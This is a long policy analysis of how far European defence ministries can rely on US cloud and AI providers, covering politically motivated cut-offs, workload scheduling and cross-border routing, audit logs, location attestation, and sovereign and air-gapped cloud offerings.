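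Jarnecki found, from data gathered up to April 2025, that no provider had suspended a national security cloud service on its own initiative. The cases before Unit 8200's are consistent with this, because the ICC lost an account due to sanctions, the government decided to suspend the Maxar accounts, and Starlink is a communications network. But five months after the data ended, Microsoft took such a step against Unit 8200, so a ministry can no longer treat a voluntary cut-off as purely theoretical.

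Such cutoffs are still rare. Microsoft withdrew specific services from the Israeli military after a detailed newspaper investigation, but it did not close the military's whole account. There is no public case of an American hyperscaler choosing to cut off an allied army altogether. Secret cases could exist, since neither the provider nor the army would want to publicize them.

### Whether a provider could weaken a service secretly

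Gupta's "soft kill switch" remains a hypothesis. There is no documented case of a cloud or AI company secretly weakening a foreign armed force's service, on its own initiative or on a government's order. Doing so is technically possible, because the provider controls the machines and the model version. But poor performance alone would not prove sabotage, since a slow network, an overloaded region or a badly tested update could produce the same symptoms.

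The known examples of deliberate degradation, such as the old limits on civilian GPS, were public. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had a new filter that blocked the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic said the filter would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding. Users are notified when this happens, and the request goes to an older model. A ministry might have found the model somewhat less useful as a result, but it would have known why.

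If the drone ministry ran the same few hundred test questions every day and recorded the speed and accuracy of the answers, it would notice a sudden decline whether the cause was political or accidental, though it would not learn who was responsible. A provider that recognised the test questions could treat them differently from ordinary ones, so the ministry would need to change them from time to time.

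### Whether Washington would cut off its allies

Rudolph thinks it very unlikely that a president would end Europe's access to American technology altogether. Trade and investment between the United States and the EU totalled €1.6 trillion in 2023, and American technology companies earn much of their money in Europe. A general cut-off would hurt those companies immediately and push their customers permanently towards other suppliers. Rudolph believes even a hint of one could do lasting damage.

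Milward made a similar argument to the British committee, saying there was "very little argument" for cutting off an ally that buys so much American technology. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that the Americans had been "threatening to invade Greenland". A month earlier Trump had threatened tariffs on eight NATO allies over the island, then backed down. The weak point of this economic argument is its assumption that a government will not damage its own interests in a quarrel with its friends. But Trump's retreat is some evidence that economic costs do influence such decisions.

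Europe could also retaliate. The EU's 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument is a law that allows it to answer economic pressure by restricting foreign services or excluding companies from public contracts, even if some member states disagree. The EU had never used it when Rudolph wrote in August 2025, so its value as a deterrent is uncertain. Retaliation would also take time, and a ministry that had lost its command system would need help the same day.

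The argument from self-interest is much weaker against selective cut-offs. Rudolph notes that a president could restrict only some EU members. If Washington cut off one small country, or one ministry, the providers would lose little revenue, and other governments might hesitate to retaliate on its behalf. The ICC and Maxar cases were both selective, and in both the US government was using access in a political dispute. A defence ministry is most likely to face such a cut-off when it is fighting in a way that Washington opposes, which is also when it most needs its systems.

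Self-interest also does not prevent a cut-off that isn't aimed at allies. Fear of hacking prompted the June order, and European users lost Fable because the order covered everyone who was not American. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the order may be the "tip of the spear" as governments come to treat AI development as a security matter. If so, restrictions of this kind are more likely than a deliberate break with Europe, and they will affect the newest models first.

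Allied governments have responded by asking for better access. Leaders at the G7 summit in June reportedly discussed a channel that would restore access for vetted allies and companies. An analysis published by the University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees with the US government instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee could have preserved allies' access in June if it had exempted them by name and Anthropic had been able to distinguish their users from others. Washington could still withdraw the guarantee in a serious dispute.

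## How software decides where a workload runs, and whether a customer can check

A ministry can have good assurances about who may read its data and still not know which country a workload runs in. The orchestration software places workloads according to rules set by the ministry and the provider, and if a rule is loosely written, the software can send work abroad without anyone ordering it.

### How a scheduler picks a machine

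Many clouds place workloads with Kubernetes, an open-source orchestration program. It manages a cluster (a group of machines under one control plane), and its scheduler assigns each new workload to a machine.

Suppose the drone ministry wants to start another copy of its vehicle detector. According to Kubernetes, its scheduler first filters out machines that lack the free capacity the program needs or that break a hard rule. It then scores the remaining machines, for example by how close they are to the program's data, and assigns the program to the one with the highest score. If no machine passes the filter, the program waits until a suitable one becomes available.

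The ministry can write a location rule for either step. Machines carry labels, such as the name of their zone, and Kubernetes' *Assigning Pods to Nodes* describes two kinds of rule that use them. A "required" rule applies in the filtering step and excludes any machine without the right label. A "preferred" rule applies in the scoring step. The ministry gives it a weight between 1 and 100, which the scheduler adds to a matching machine's other scores.

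The scheduler can therefore place a program abroad despite a preferred rule for home machines, even when a home machine is free. If a home machine scores 30 on other criteria and gets 50 for its location, its total is 80, and the scheduler will instead pick a foreign machine that scores 90 because it is nearly idle. If no home machine is free, the scheduler places the program abroad regardless of the weight given to location.

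Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, makes the same point about limits on carbon and water. Software that weighs a limit against other goals will exceed it when doing so improves performance or lowers the price enough, so only a hard constraint can enforce a legal maximum. A data residency law also sets a legal limit, so a ministry bound by one needs software that treats it as a hard constraint.

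Even a required rule is checked only when the scheduler places the program, which is why its full name ends in "IgnoredDuringExecution". If someone later corrects a machine's label, a program already running there continues to run. The label is also just text, and according to Kubernetes, the values of the standard labels depend on the cloud provider and may not be reliable. Administrators can use protected labels to prevent a hacked machine from relabelling itself as domestic, but they can still mislabel the machine themselves. In a managed service, the provider's staff control the labels and the scheduler, so the ministry has to trust the provider to carry out its rule.

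### How work leaves the region

The scheduler by itself rarely sends anything across a border, because a cluster usually stays within one region. Kubernetes' *Running in multiple zones* describes a typical cluster as spreading over several zones of a region. The scheduler also puts a program that needs a particular disk in the same zone as that disk. But Kubernetes has no built-in protection against losing every zone in a region at once, as nearly happened in the UAE. Customers who want that protection add software above the cluster, and that software can send workloads across borders.

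Karmada, for example, manages many clusters as a group. Its rules can list the regions a workload may use or must avoid, and an example in its documentation excludes a single American region. For residency, a list of permitted regions is much safer, because a ministry that only excludes regions allows every region the provider opens later until someone updates the list. When a cluster fails, Karmada moves its workloads to other "best-fit" clusters, and the country affects that choice only if the customer has written it into the rules.

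Other tools move requests but leave the programs where they are. Google sells a gateway that sits in front of clusters in several regions and reroutes requests when one region has problems or runs out of capacity, according to Google Cloud. A related product lets AI inference use accelerators in other regions when the main one runs short, following preferences that the customer sets (Google Cloud). Rerouting can keep a service running when a region is damaged, which would have helped a ministry in the Gulf in March 2026, but it can also send the service's data abroad when a region is only busy.

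Data can also leave while the workload stays in place, through backups, foreign support staff and telemetry (the automatic reports a system sends about its own condition). Stark and Wilkie add that few sovereignty frameworks define who may decide on a failover (the switch to a standby site) during a crisis. If the ministry has not named anyone, the software follows whatever setting an engineer chose months earlier.

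### What happens when a region is full

Suppose the analysts' question-answering tool runs in a domestic region that can handle 100 requests a second, and that 130 arrive.

Under a soft rule, the software serves 100 requests at home and sends the other 30, or 23% of the total, abroad. Every analyst gets an answer at the usual speed and sees no error message, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

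Under a hard rule, those 30 requests have to wait or fail. If they wait, the queue grows by 30 every second. After one minute 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 18 seconds to reach the front. After ten minutes the wait is three minutes. If demand then drops to 80 a second, the region has only 20 a second to spare, so it needs 15 minutes to clear the backlog. Most systems would start rejecting requests long before the queue grew that large.

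The soft rule looks better on an ordinary day, but demand for a military tool peaks during operations, so the requests that go abroad are the ones sent then. In an ordinary public region, a surge of work from other customers can also force the ministry's requests out of the region.

A ministry could pay for spare accelerators that sit idle most of the year. It would be cheaper to sort the requests, applying a hard rule to questions about current operations and a soft one to questions about leave policy. That works only if someone classifies the requests correctly before they reach the router.

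### Where AI services send requests

A customer of a finished AI service sends requests to a network address, called an endpoint, and the provider picks the machine using a scheduler the customer never sees. All three hyperscalers sell this service with a narrow, a middle or a wide geographic range in which requests may run.

| Service | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | One region | A fixed list of regions in one geography, such as the EU | Any commercial AWS region |
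| Microsoft Foundry | One Azure geography, such as Japan | A data zone: the US, the EU or Asia-Pacific | Any Azure region |
| Google Cloud | One country or, for some models, the whole EU | The US or the EU | Any Google Cloud location |

Not every model is available in every form. According to AWS's documentation, its wide form is about 10% cheaper than its middle one, so a buyer who compares only prices will tend to choose it.

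AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* shows how the middle form works in practice. If a customer in Zurich picks the "EU" option for Claude Sonnet 4.5, AWS may process a request in Zurich, Frankfurt, Paris, Milan, Stockholm, Ireland or Spain. It includes a log entry from October 2025 for a request made in Zurich and processed in Spain. Nothing went wrong, because the customer had chosen this option and the prompt travelled encrypted over AWS's own network. But Switzerland is not in the EU, and a Swiss official who assumed that the "EU" option kept requests in Switzerland would have been mistaken.

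AWS promises never to change the list of regions behind a geographic option. If it opens a new European region, it has to create a new option, which the customer can decline. But the global list grows as AWS expands. Both geographic and global routing can reach regions that the customer never switched on in its account.

AWS's pages don't quite agree about what happens to a prompt in the destination region. The Swiss guide says prompts and answers exist there only in memory. *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* says AWS may store them for abuse detection in destination regions that customers normally have to switch on. A ministry should plan for the possibility that AWS will store them.

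Microsoft's data zones are less stable than AWS's lists. In May 2026 the EU zone covered regions in nine countries, including Norway and Switzerland, and Microsoft may add more within its EU boundary without notice. The documented terms for regional deployments, the narrower option, have also loosened. Under the June 2026 documentation, these deployments processed data in the deployment region. *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?* (Hamamoto, 2026) notes that by August the wording allowed Microsoft to move processing between regions of the same geography for operational reasons. For Japan that means Tokyo or Osaka, which few people would mind. The Asia-Pacific data zone is a greater concern for Japanese customers who choose it, because Microsoft may process their requests in "any Asia Pacific nation" and publishes no fixed list of countries.

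Customers that keep processing in their own country also lose access to some of the newest models. Hamamoto, whose company sells AI services in Japan, counted the entries in Microsoft's list of OpenAI models for its Tokyo region on 6 September 2026. There were 37 for global processing. For processing inside Japan, there were five on pay-as-you-go terms and 15 for customers who reserved capacity, and neither group included the newest family, GPT-5.6.

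A service with a European endpoint may also process requests elsewhere. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's models on Microsoft's platform had an endpoint in Sweden, but Microsoft sold them only with global or American processing. A request that entered in Sweden could run anywhere. One practitioner said a big Dutch bank had barred its staff from using the models for this reason. At the time, OpenAI's models on the same platform had a European data zone, and Anthropic had listed a European option as coming later in the year.

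Google Cloud says customers who use its global endpoint "can't control or know" which region handles a request. Depending on the model, a request sent to a French or German endpoint may stay in that country or go elsewhere in the EU. As of May 2026, Google Cloud did not guarantee where it would process requests sent to endpoints in the Middle East.

Customers of all three companies can avoid global routing, though often only by giving up a model they want. Global routing is also more convenient. Microsoft, for example, describes its global pay-as-you-go deployment as a common starting point, gives it the highest initial usage limits, and releases new models there first. It is also testing a feature called instant access, which lets developers call a model with no setup and can run their requests in any Azure region. An engineer at the ministry who wanted to test an idea quickly would probably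 use it.

### Copilot at peak load

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, works much like the overflow example. Microsoft promises Copilot's EU customers that their data stays within an "EU Data Boundary". In spring 2026 it introduced "flex routing", which Microsoft says lets it process their requests in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks.

Flex routing is on by default for organisations in the EU and the European Free Trade Association that signed up after 25 March 2026. Microsoft told existing customers to check their notices. One notice, reposted in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, told the customer that the setting was already on and would take effect on 17 April. If an administrator switches it off, all processing stays inside the boundary, even at busy times. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?*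 (2026) advised administrators to check the setting first.

Microsoft also says that data is encrypted in transit and in storage, and that it is stored in the EU except for limited pseudonymised data. Neither assurance covers processing. A prompt sent to Virginia at a busy hour is readable in the memory of the machine that processes it.

For some countries, Microsoft also offers to process Copilot requests inside national borders "under normal operations". This is in effect a preferred rule, so processing could move abroad in other conditions. A ministry would want to know which conditions count as abnormal, since war might be one of them. Copilot is an office tool unrelated to targeting, but officers use such tools to draft orders and summarise meetings.

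### Whether government regions differ

The versions of these services for American government customers put tighter limits on where workloads run. Azure Government has no global option. According to Microsoft, its data zone consists of two regions, in Arizona and Virginia, and a customer can also choose just one of them. AWS runs a separate pair of regions called GovCloud, where it offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 through a routing option that covers only those two regions (AWS, 2025).

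GovCloud also shows that overflow need not cross a border. Customers can reserve capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) explains that requests beyond that capacity go automatically to the pay-as-you-go service. The customer pays a different rate for these requests, but they stay on the government routing option.

For data at the Pentagon's Impact Level 5, or data under US arms export rules, Google Cloud recommends its middle form, the multi-region endpoints, and warns that they are only one part of compliance. The narrower single-location endpoints are not suitable for that work, though a buyer might guess the opposite from the names.

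A customer can send its own traffic outside the government cloud. AWS News Feed's *Unlocking AI models in Standard AWS Regions from AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026) summarises an AWS guide to calling models in ordinary commercial regions from inside GovCloud. The quickest of its three methods uses the public internet, and the guide calls for a compliance review first. Agencies presumably want this because the commercial regions have models that GovCloud lacks. The traffic may stay in the United States, but it leaves GovCloud, and an official who knows only that the application "runs in GovCloud" would not realise this.

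GovCloud and Azure Government serve American agencies and their contractors, so they don't directly help a European ministry. But they show that, when a large enough customer insists, their providers can build a service that cannot send requests abroad.

### Why training moves less easily

Inference splits into small, independent requests, so a router can send one abroad and keep the next in the country. Training doesn't split that way because the accelerators work on one model together. They have to exchange results after every step, and each waits for the slowest.

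Suppose the vehicle detector has 100 million weights and stores each in two bytes. The machines must then exchange about 200 megabytes at every step. This takes 4 milliseconds on a 400-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre, and 160 milliseconds on a 10-gigabit-per-second line between two countries. If the calculation itself takes a tenth of a second, a cluster split across the border would be idle more than 60% of the time. A large language model has thousands of times as many weights, and the delay grows with the number of weights.

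Power and cooling also make training hard to move. Cruzes points out that a region with enough chips still can't use them if the site lacks the electricity or cooling, so the power and cooling equipment has to be in place beforehand. Batch analysis is far easier to move. If the ministry runs its finished detector over last month's footage, nobody is waiting for the results, so any site with spare chips will do.

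A whole training job can still move to another cluster, though its parts must stay together. Engineers save the model at intervals and can restart from the latest copy elsewhere, as long as the footage goes too. Some software automates the choice of cluster. KubeCon India (2026) slides headed "Global Accelerator Chasing" describe MultiKueue, which sends batch AI jobs to whichever region has free accelerators. Researchers submit jobs at a single entry point and don't need to know how the clusters are laid out. Without a location rule, a ministry analyst could send the entire drone archive abroad in one job, a far larger leak than 30 questions a second.

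### Whether a defence workload has crossed a border by accident

There is no well-known public case of a defence workload leaving its country without its owner intending it. In the closest case, commands from Microsoft engineers in China reached the Pentagon's workload, but the workload itself did not move. Unit 8200 stored intercepted calls in the Netherlands under its own arrangement with Microsoft. As far as anyone has reported, the customer knew about the AI processing that Israel's Nimbus contract left abroad.

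The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that rerouting doesn't happen. If a rerouted request leaves any trace, it is usually a line in the customer's own log, and a ministry that found one would have good reason not to disclose it. The civilian services show how easily rerouting could happen, and in most of those examples the likely cause would be the customer's own settings.

### What the logs show

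On AWS, the ministry can look up where its requests ran. Each entry in CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, has a field for the region that processed the request, and the entries stay in the region where the request began. AWS shows the last 90 days of entries by default, and the ministry can arrange to keep entries longer. The ministry could use the region field to work out what share of its requests went abroad on any given day.

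Whether a customer has a record of a request depends on which Bedrock endpoint handled it. One endpoint logs every inference call automatically, but another does so only if the customer turns the feature on and pays for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. A ministry that switched endpoints could lose this record without noticing.

Since a transfer appears in a log only after it has happened, the ministry would do better to block it. On AWS it can forbid regions for the whole organisation, and if a routing option includes even one forbidden region, the request fails. This enforces the restriction, but the request fails even if the option also includes regions that are still allowed. On Azure, an administrator can stop staff from creating global deployments. Hamamoto strongly recommends this over a written policy, which breaks the first time somebody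 under deadline pressure creates the wrong deployment, and it may take months for anyone to find out. Customers should also watch for changes in the terms. Microsoft, for example, recorded in a public change log that its new global deployment type could take customer data outside the EU boundary.

These controls probably catch the great majority of accidental transfers. They would not detect a transfer that the provider hid, for example under a secret government order, because the provider writes the logs and enforces the blocks. Detecting a hidden transfer requires evidence that the provider can't easily fabricate.

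### Attestation

An ordinary attestation doesn't show a customer where a workload runs. The signature comes from the hardware, but the attestation doesn't include the chip's location, so a processor in Frankfurt and one in Virginia can produce equally valid statements.

Someone has to record where the chip is. In a design the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2015, an administrator stores a location tag in a secure component of each server when it is installed, and the orchestration software checks the signed tag before it places a workload there. This is much better than a plain Kubernetes label because a person with ordinary access to the control plane can't easily change the tag later. But the tag only records where the administrator believed the server was at installation, and it stays the same if someone moves the server to another country.

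The ministry could send its own inspector to the data centre to list the chips and seal the racks, then accept signed responses only from the listed chips. An attacker who extracts a chip's secret key, as in the TEE.fail attack, can still defeat this check by signing as that chip from anywhere in the world.

### Timing

The ministry can use the speed of light to work out the maximum distance to a machine. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the ministry sends a machine a random number and gets it back, signed, in 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the machine is within 400 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because real cables take detours and the machine needs time to sign. A dishonest operator can make a machine look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer. However, radio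 signals travel through air about 50% faster than light through fibre, so an operator with a dedicated radio link could stretch the limit to 600 kilometres.

Frankfurt and Milan are both within 400 kilometres of Zurich, so the test could not prove that a machine was in Switzerland. A 4-millisecond reply would still be decent evidence, because AWS gives typical delays of 5 milliseconds from Zurich to Milan and 7 to Frankfurt. The ministry can narrow the area by testing from several cities, since the machine has to be within range of all of them.

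The test doesn't work on ordinary AI answers, because a language model typically takes seconds to reply, and the normal variation in that time hides the roughly 29 milliseconds added by the detour from Zurich to Spain. Timing only the connection doesn't work either. Google's global service ends the encrypted connection as close to the customer as possible, so a ministry would measure a quick response from a nearby server even if the model ran on another continent. For the test to work, the accelerator that does the computation has to sign the random number itself, and its attestation has to show that it is running the ministry's model.

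Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates which country a chip is in, amid concern about chips being smuggled to China. The software uses the chip's confidential computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, and owners can choose whether to install it. An Nvidia official said it was about as accurate as other internet location services, which suggests that it can usually identify the country but not the building. A ministry that rents its chips would need the provider to install the software and share the results, and would be relying on an American company for the measurements.

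Even a perfect location test proves only that one machine was nearby when it responded. The ministry can test storage in a similar way by requesting randomly chosen pieces of its encrypted archive and timing the replies. Fast replies would show that a copy is nearby, but not whether another copy exists abroad, because copying a file doesn't change the original or slow later replies from the local machine. To rule out a second copy, the ministry would have to control every connection through which the data could leave.

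## What sovereign and air-gapped clouds can guarantee

A ministry that wants to control every connection out of a data centre can buy a cloud with few or no outside connections. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell such clouds, either directly or through European companies. A defence customer needs to know who owns the operating company, who can administer the cloud, where its updates come from, and whether it keeps running if it loses its outside connections.

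### Amazon's separate European cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. According to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026), the company plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in it. The new cloud operates separately from AWS's existing cloud, so customers need a new account to use it. It has its own login and billing systems and, as InfoQ (2026) reports, its own name servers under European internet domains. It opened with about 90 of AWS's 240 services.

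A German parent company runs the AWS European Sovereign Cloud through three subsidiaries, which employ the staff, own the infrastructure and hold the digital certificates that prove the machines' identity. The two managing directors are EU citizens who live in the EU, and one also heads AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. The five-member advisory board has three Amazon employees and two outsiders, one a retired French general who held a senior NATO command. But Amazon owns the whole structure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) calls the cloud a tremendous advance that nevertheless remains under Amazon's overall control in the United States.

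Only AWS staff working in the EU run the cloud. They must be EU residents or citizens, so for now an American living in Berlin could do the job. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens.

### The exceptions in AWS's contract

AWS (2025) makes its promises in an addendum that applies automatically to every customer of its European cloud. AWS states that its staff outside the EU have no technical means of reaching customers' content, or the permissions, labels and settings that customers create. It warrants that only its EU-based staff operate the services, and promises 12 months' notice before it closes the region. A ministry could sue AWS for breaking any of these promises.

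The promises about location and notice both have exceptions for legal obligations. AWS may move content out of the EU if it must do so to comply with a "valid and binding order of a governmental body". If the law requires AWS to close the region, it must give only as much notice as is "reasonably practicable", rather than 12 months. Neither exception specifies European law, so an American order could presumably trigger both. The notice promise also covers only the closure of the whole region, so a ministry could not rely on it if AWS closed just that ministry's account because of sanctions.

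When a government demands data, AWS also commits to trying to redirect the government to the customer, telling the customer if the law allows, and challenging any order that conflicts with EU law. If the challenge fails, AWS hands over the minimum that satisfies the order.

The addendum's boldest claim is that the cloud can operate "independently and indefinitely". AWS promises that without any connection to infrastructure outside the EU, customers could still retrieve their content, European staff would still run the services, and security would stay at the agreed level. Amazon adds that in exceptional cases, authorised staff in the EU could maintain the services using a replica of the source code.

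These measures are meant to keep the cloud running if its network connection to America is cut, but a US government order would reach it through its owner, Amazon. Even if the cloud could run for years without America, it could stop within a day if Amazon told its German managers to shut it down. Those managers must act in the interest of the German company and obey European law, so they might refuse. Nobody knows what would happen then, because they have never received such an order.

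### Microsoft's range

Microsoft offers several degrees of control instead of one separate cloud. In Paris on 20 October 2026, it announced new safeguards for its ordinary European regions. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Data Guardian, under which a European partner oversees Microsoft engineers' remote logins to customers' systems. A second tool, Production Touch Ledger, records that access in a tamper-evident log.

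The ledger would give a ministry better evidence than ordinary logs, but Data Guardian will help only if its overseers are better qualified than the Pentagon's digital escorts were and have the authority to stop an engineer.

*Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reports that customers can also keep their master encryption keys on hardware owned by them or a trusted third party. A new control panel is meant to show customers gaps in their protection and how easily they could move each workload. None of these measures would keep the service running if Microsoft had to close the account.

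Azure Local goes further by running a version of Microsoft's cloud in the customer's own data centre, with or without a connection to Microsoft. Foundry Local, which Microsoft released for Azure Local in November 2026, runs AI models on site (Microsoft, 2026). The drone ministry could use it to run the vehicle detector and a language model whose weights the ministry had downloaded. Foundry Local can also index the ministry's documents and let the model search them, which comes close to the analysts' question-answering tool. Programmers at a disconnected site can't use the usual version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but they can use local models instead.

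Several parts that a defence customer would want are still in preview, which means customers can try them before Microsoft finishes them. One is Blob Storage, the natural place to keep a large archive of drone video. InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) notes that Microsoft has also announced support for Nvidia's large HGX B300 systems but has given no date. For now, the disconnected product looks better suited to running models than to training large ones.

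Another preview feature lets a customer switch Azure Local from connected to disconnected. The control plane moves to the customer's site while the virtual machines and data stay where they are. This could be useful to a ministry that wanted the convenience of a connected cloud in peacetime. But the connected version is managed through Azure, so a ministry that waited until Microsoft had closed its account might no longer be able to switch. It would be safer to rehearse the switch and make it at the first sign of a dispute.

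### The promise to go to court, and the code in Switzerland

In April 2025, two months after the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC's prosecutor, Microsoft promised to fight any order to suspend its European cloud. According to Microsoft's *One year on* (2026), the company's contracts with European national governments and the European Commission now legally require it to "promptly and vigorously contest in court" a suspension order from any government.

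A government could therefore take action against Microsoft for failing to sue, but not for losing. The service could also stop long before a judgment, because Microsoft would have to obey the order unless a judge suspended it. Anthropic failed to get such a suspension from the D.C. Circuit in its own dispute. The promise applies to orders to suspend or end "cloud operations in Europe", and Microsoft could argue that a sanction on one ministry is not such an order. A ministry would be safer if the contract said that the duty covers the ministry's account.

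Microsoft similarly promises to challenge any government demand for European public bodies' data where it has a legal basis to do so, and to compensate the customer's users if it discloses their data in breach of the GDPR. This might help a soldier whose personnel file Microsoft disclosed, but the compensation offers the ministry little protection for its drone footage, which mostly falls outside the GDPR.

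According to ITPro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands*, Microsoft also said it would keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if it had to suspend services. This resembles software escrow, in which a third party holds a supplier's code so that customers can maintain a product if the supplier no longer can.

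To keep a cloud running, the partner needs the source code, the tools that turn it into working software, the keys that sign updates so that machines accept them, and engineers who know the very large codebase well. The partner needs access before a ban because the US Commerce Department's past opinions on remote cloud use did not exempt transfers of source code. Handing over the code after a ban might require a licence, which the ban was meant to deny.

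The arrangements also cover some customers better than others. In 2025, according to The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans*, Microsoft was already preparing its French and German partners, Bleu and Delos, to carry on without it, but had yet to arrange the same for its own public data centres. Its president, Brad Smith, spoke then of a court requiring Microsoft to suspend services, although sanctions and export controls normally come from government departments. Bloomberg Government's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) reports that, under a later agreement, the German software company SAP, which owns Delos, will keep Microsoft's services running for Delos's government clients in emergencies, including sanctions. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* describes the deal as a memorandum of understanding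 that gives Delos legal rights to the code it needs.

### American software under European owners

Delos and Bleu are among the clouds in which a European company owns and runs the machines and an American company supplies the software. According to heise online's *SAP*, Delos, an SAP subsidiary, owns its cloud, the German firm Arvato Systems operates the data centres, and Microsoft gives the authorities the source code of every update. The design meets the requirements for VS-NfD, the lowest German secrecy level, so a ministry would need something stricter for secret plans. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, follows a similar model.

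S3NS, the Thales venture, does the same with Google's software and has nearly 200 staff in France, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, reports that S3NS passed 276 requirements to qualify under SecNumCloud, a demanding cloud standard from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI that includes protection against foreign laws that reach across borders. ANSSI's decision specifies that the qualification covers rented machines, platforms and services for running containers (packaged programs). In March 2026 the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, were still on S3NS's 18-month plan, so French customers got sovereign storage and ordinary computing before they got Google's AI tools.

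In 2022, S3NS planned to receive Google's updates through a separate incoming network built on ANSSI-certified equipment, according to L'Informaticien (2022), and could audit the source code if it had doubts. It would also manage users' identities and the root certificates, so that nobody at Google could use these to lock customers out. Le Monde (2022) adds that S3NS staff would run security tests before installing anything. Google's engineers could help after a serious incident, but only while escorted by Thales and filmed.

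These were plans for a product that did not yet exist, though ANSSI's later approval suggests that the finished arrangement is sound. Such tests are good at catching a faulty update but less likely to catch a flaw deliberately hidden in a very large program. S3NS can also hold back an update it distrusts, but while it does, its customers are left with weaknesses that attackers may already know about.

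Local ownership limits what a US order can achieve, because Google can stop supplying S3NS but cannot switch off its machines. Bleu and Delos have also agreed to help each other in extreme situations such as military conflict or a cyberattack. This would help if only one of them were attacked, but both run Microsoft's software, so a ban on supplying it would affect both at once.

### What each cloud does without its outside links

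None of the providers has published a test in which one of these clouds ran for a stated time with all its outside links cut. When AWS launched its European cloud, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said of this scenario, "We have to test this now". heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud* notes that the first customers had already been using the service for about six weeks. No result has become public since. In a separate project, the BSI is trying out an Azure cloud that an operator other than Microsoft runs on Delos's infrastructure, with results due by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Digital dependency*.

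AWS has had outside auditors examine its controls. It says their reports cover the design and implementation of measures such as EU staffing and separation from other regions. These are "Type 1" reports, which describe the controls on a given date. A "Type 2" report would show whether the controls worked over several months. Neither type requires a test in which the cloud is physically disconnected.

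A convincing test of whether a cloud can run independently would have to last longer than any licence or certificate in the system. If the software renews its licence every 30 days, a cloud could pass a one-week test and stop working three weeks later. The testers would also have to keep local staff from calling headquarters, because a team that needs headquarters to solve hard problems is not running the cloud independently.

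| Product | Who owns the operator | Who administers it | Where updates come from | With outside links severed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | AWS staff in the EU | AWS | AWS promises independent running; no published test |
| Microsoft's European regions with the new controls | Microsoft | Microsoft, with a European partner watching remote logins | Microsoft | Not sold for this |
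| Azure Local, disconnected | Usually the customer | The customer or its contractor | Microsoft, brought in by hand | Sold for this; some parts in preview |
| Delos and Bleu | SAP; Orange and Capgemini | The European companies | Microsoft | Emergency rights to code; German test results due |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as minority partner | S3NS | Google, after checks by S3NS | No published test |
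| Google's air-gapped cloud | The customer or a contractor | Local staff | Google, brought in by hand | Sold for this; no published endurance test |

### An air-gapped cloud after a supply ban

Suppose the drone ministry buys an air-gapped cloud from an American company and installs it on its own site. The ministry owns the machines, and its cleared staff run them. The cloud holds the drone archive, the vehicle detector and a language model whose weights the ministry has downloaded. Then the United States forbids its companies to supply the ministry.

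On the first day after the supplier withdraws support, the ministry's analysts notice no change, because the control plane is in the building and no one in America can reach it. The ministry loses the supplier's help desk and any parts still on order. It would be in a much worse position if the supplier's employees ran the site, because they might have to stop work that morning.

Licences could be another problem. The Swedish estimate of up to 30 days, which FOTI's Bacherle cited, is hard to apply to air-gapped products. Desmarais, who reports it, does not name its source or explain the calculation. The estimate concerns "US cloud software" in general, and nothing in the article indicates that it covers air-gapped versions.

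Air-gapped software cannot check its licence with the supplier's server every few weeks, as connected software can. It normally relies on a licence file that staff load by hand, and the contract determines how long the file lasts. If a ban stops the supplier from issuing new files, a ministry that loaded a one-year file 11 months earlier has about a month left, while one that loaded it the week before has almost a year. When the file expires, some software only displays a warning, while other software will not start new workloads. The ministry can find all this out before it signs, and could insist on a permanent licence for whatever version it has installed. Security certificates expire too, but the ministry's staff can renew them if it controls the root certificate.

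Over the following months the ministry misses security patches. The air gap keeps out attackers on the internet, but staff still have to bring in drone footage and documents, which can carry malicious software. When the ministry learns of a new flaw, it can switch off the affected feature, or write its own patch if it has the source code and people who understand it. Losing maintenance would take effect much more slowly than the kill switch described in headlines, but FOTI's report, as quoted by Sawers, warns that it would put the "long-term reliability and safety" of such systems at risk.

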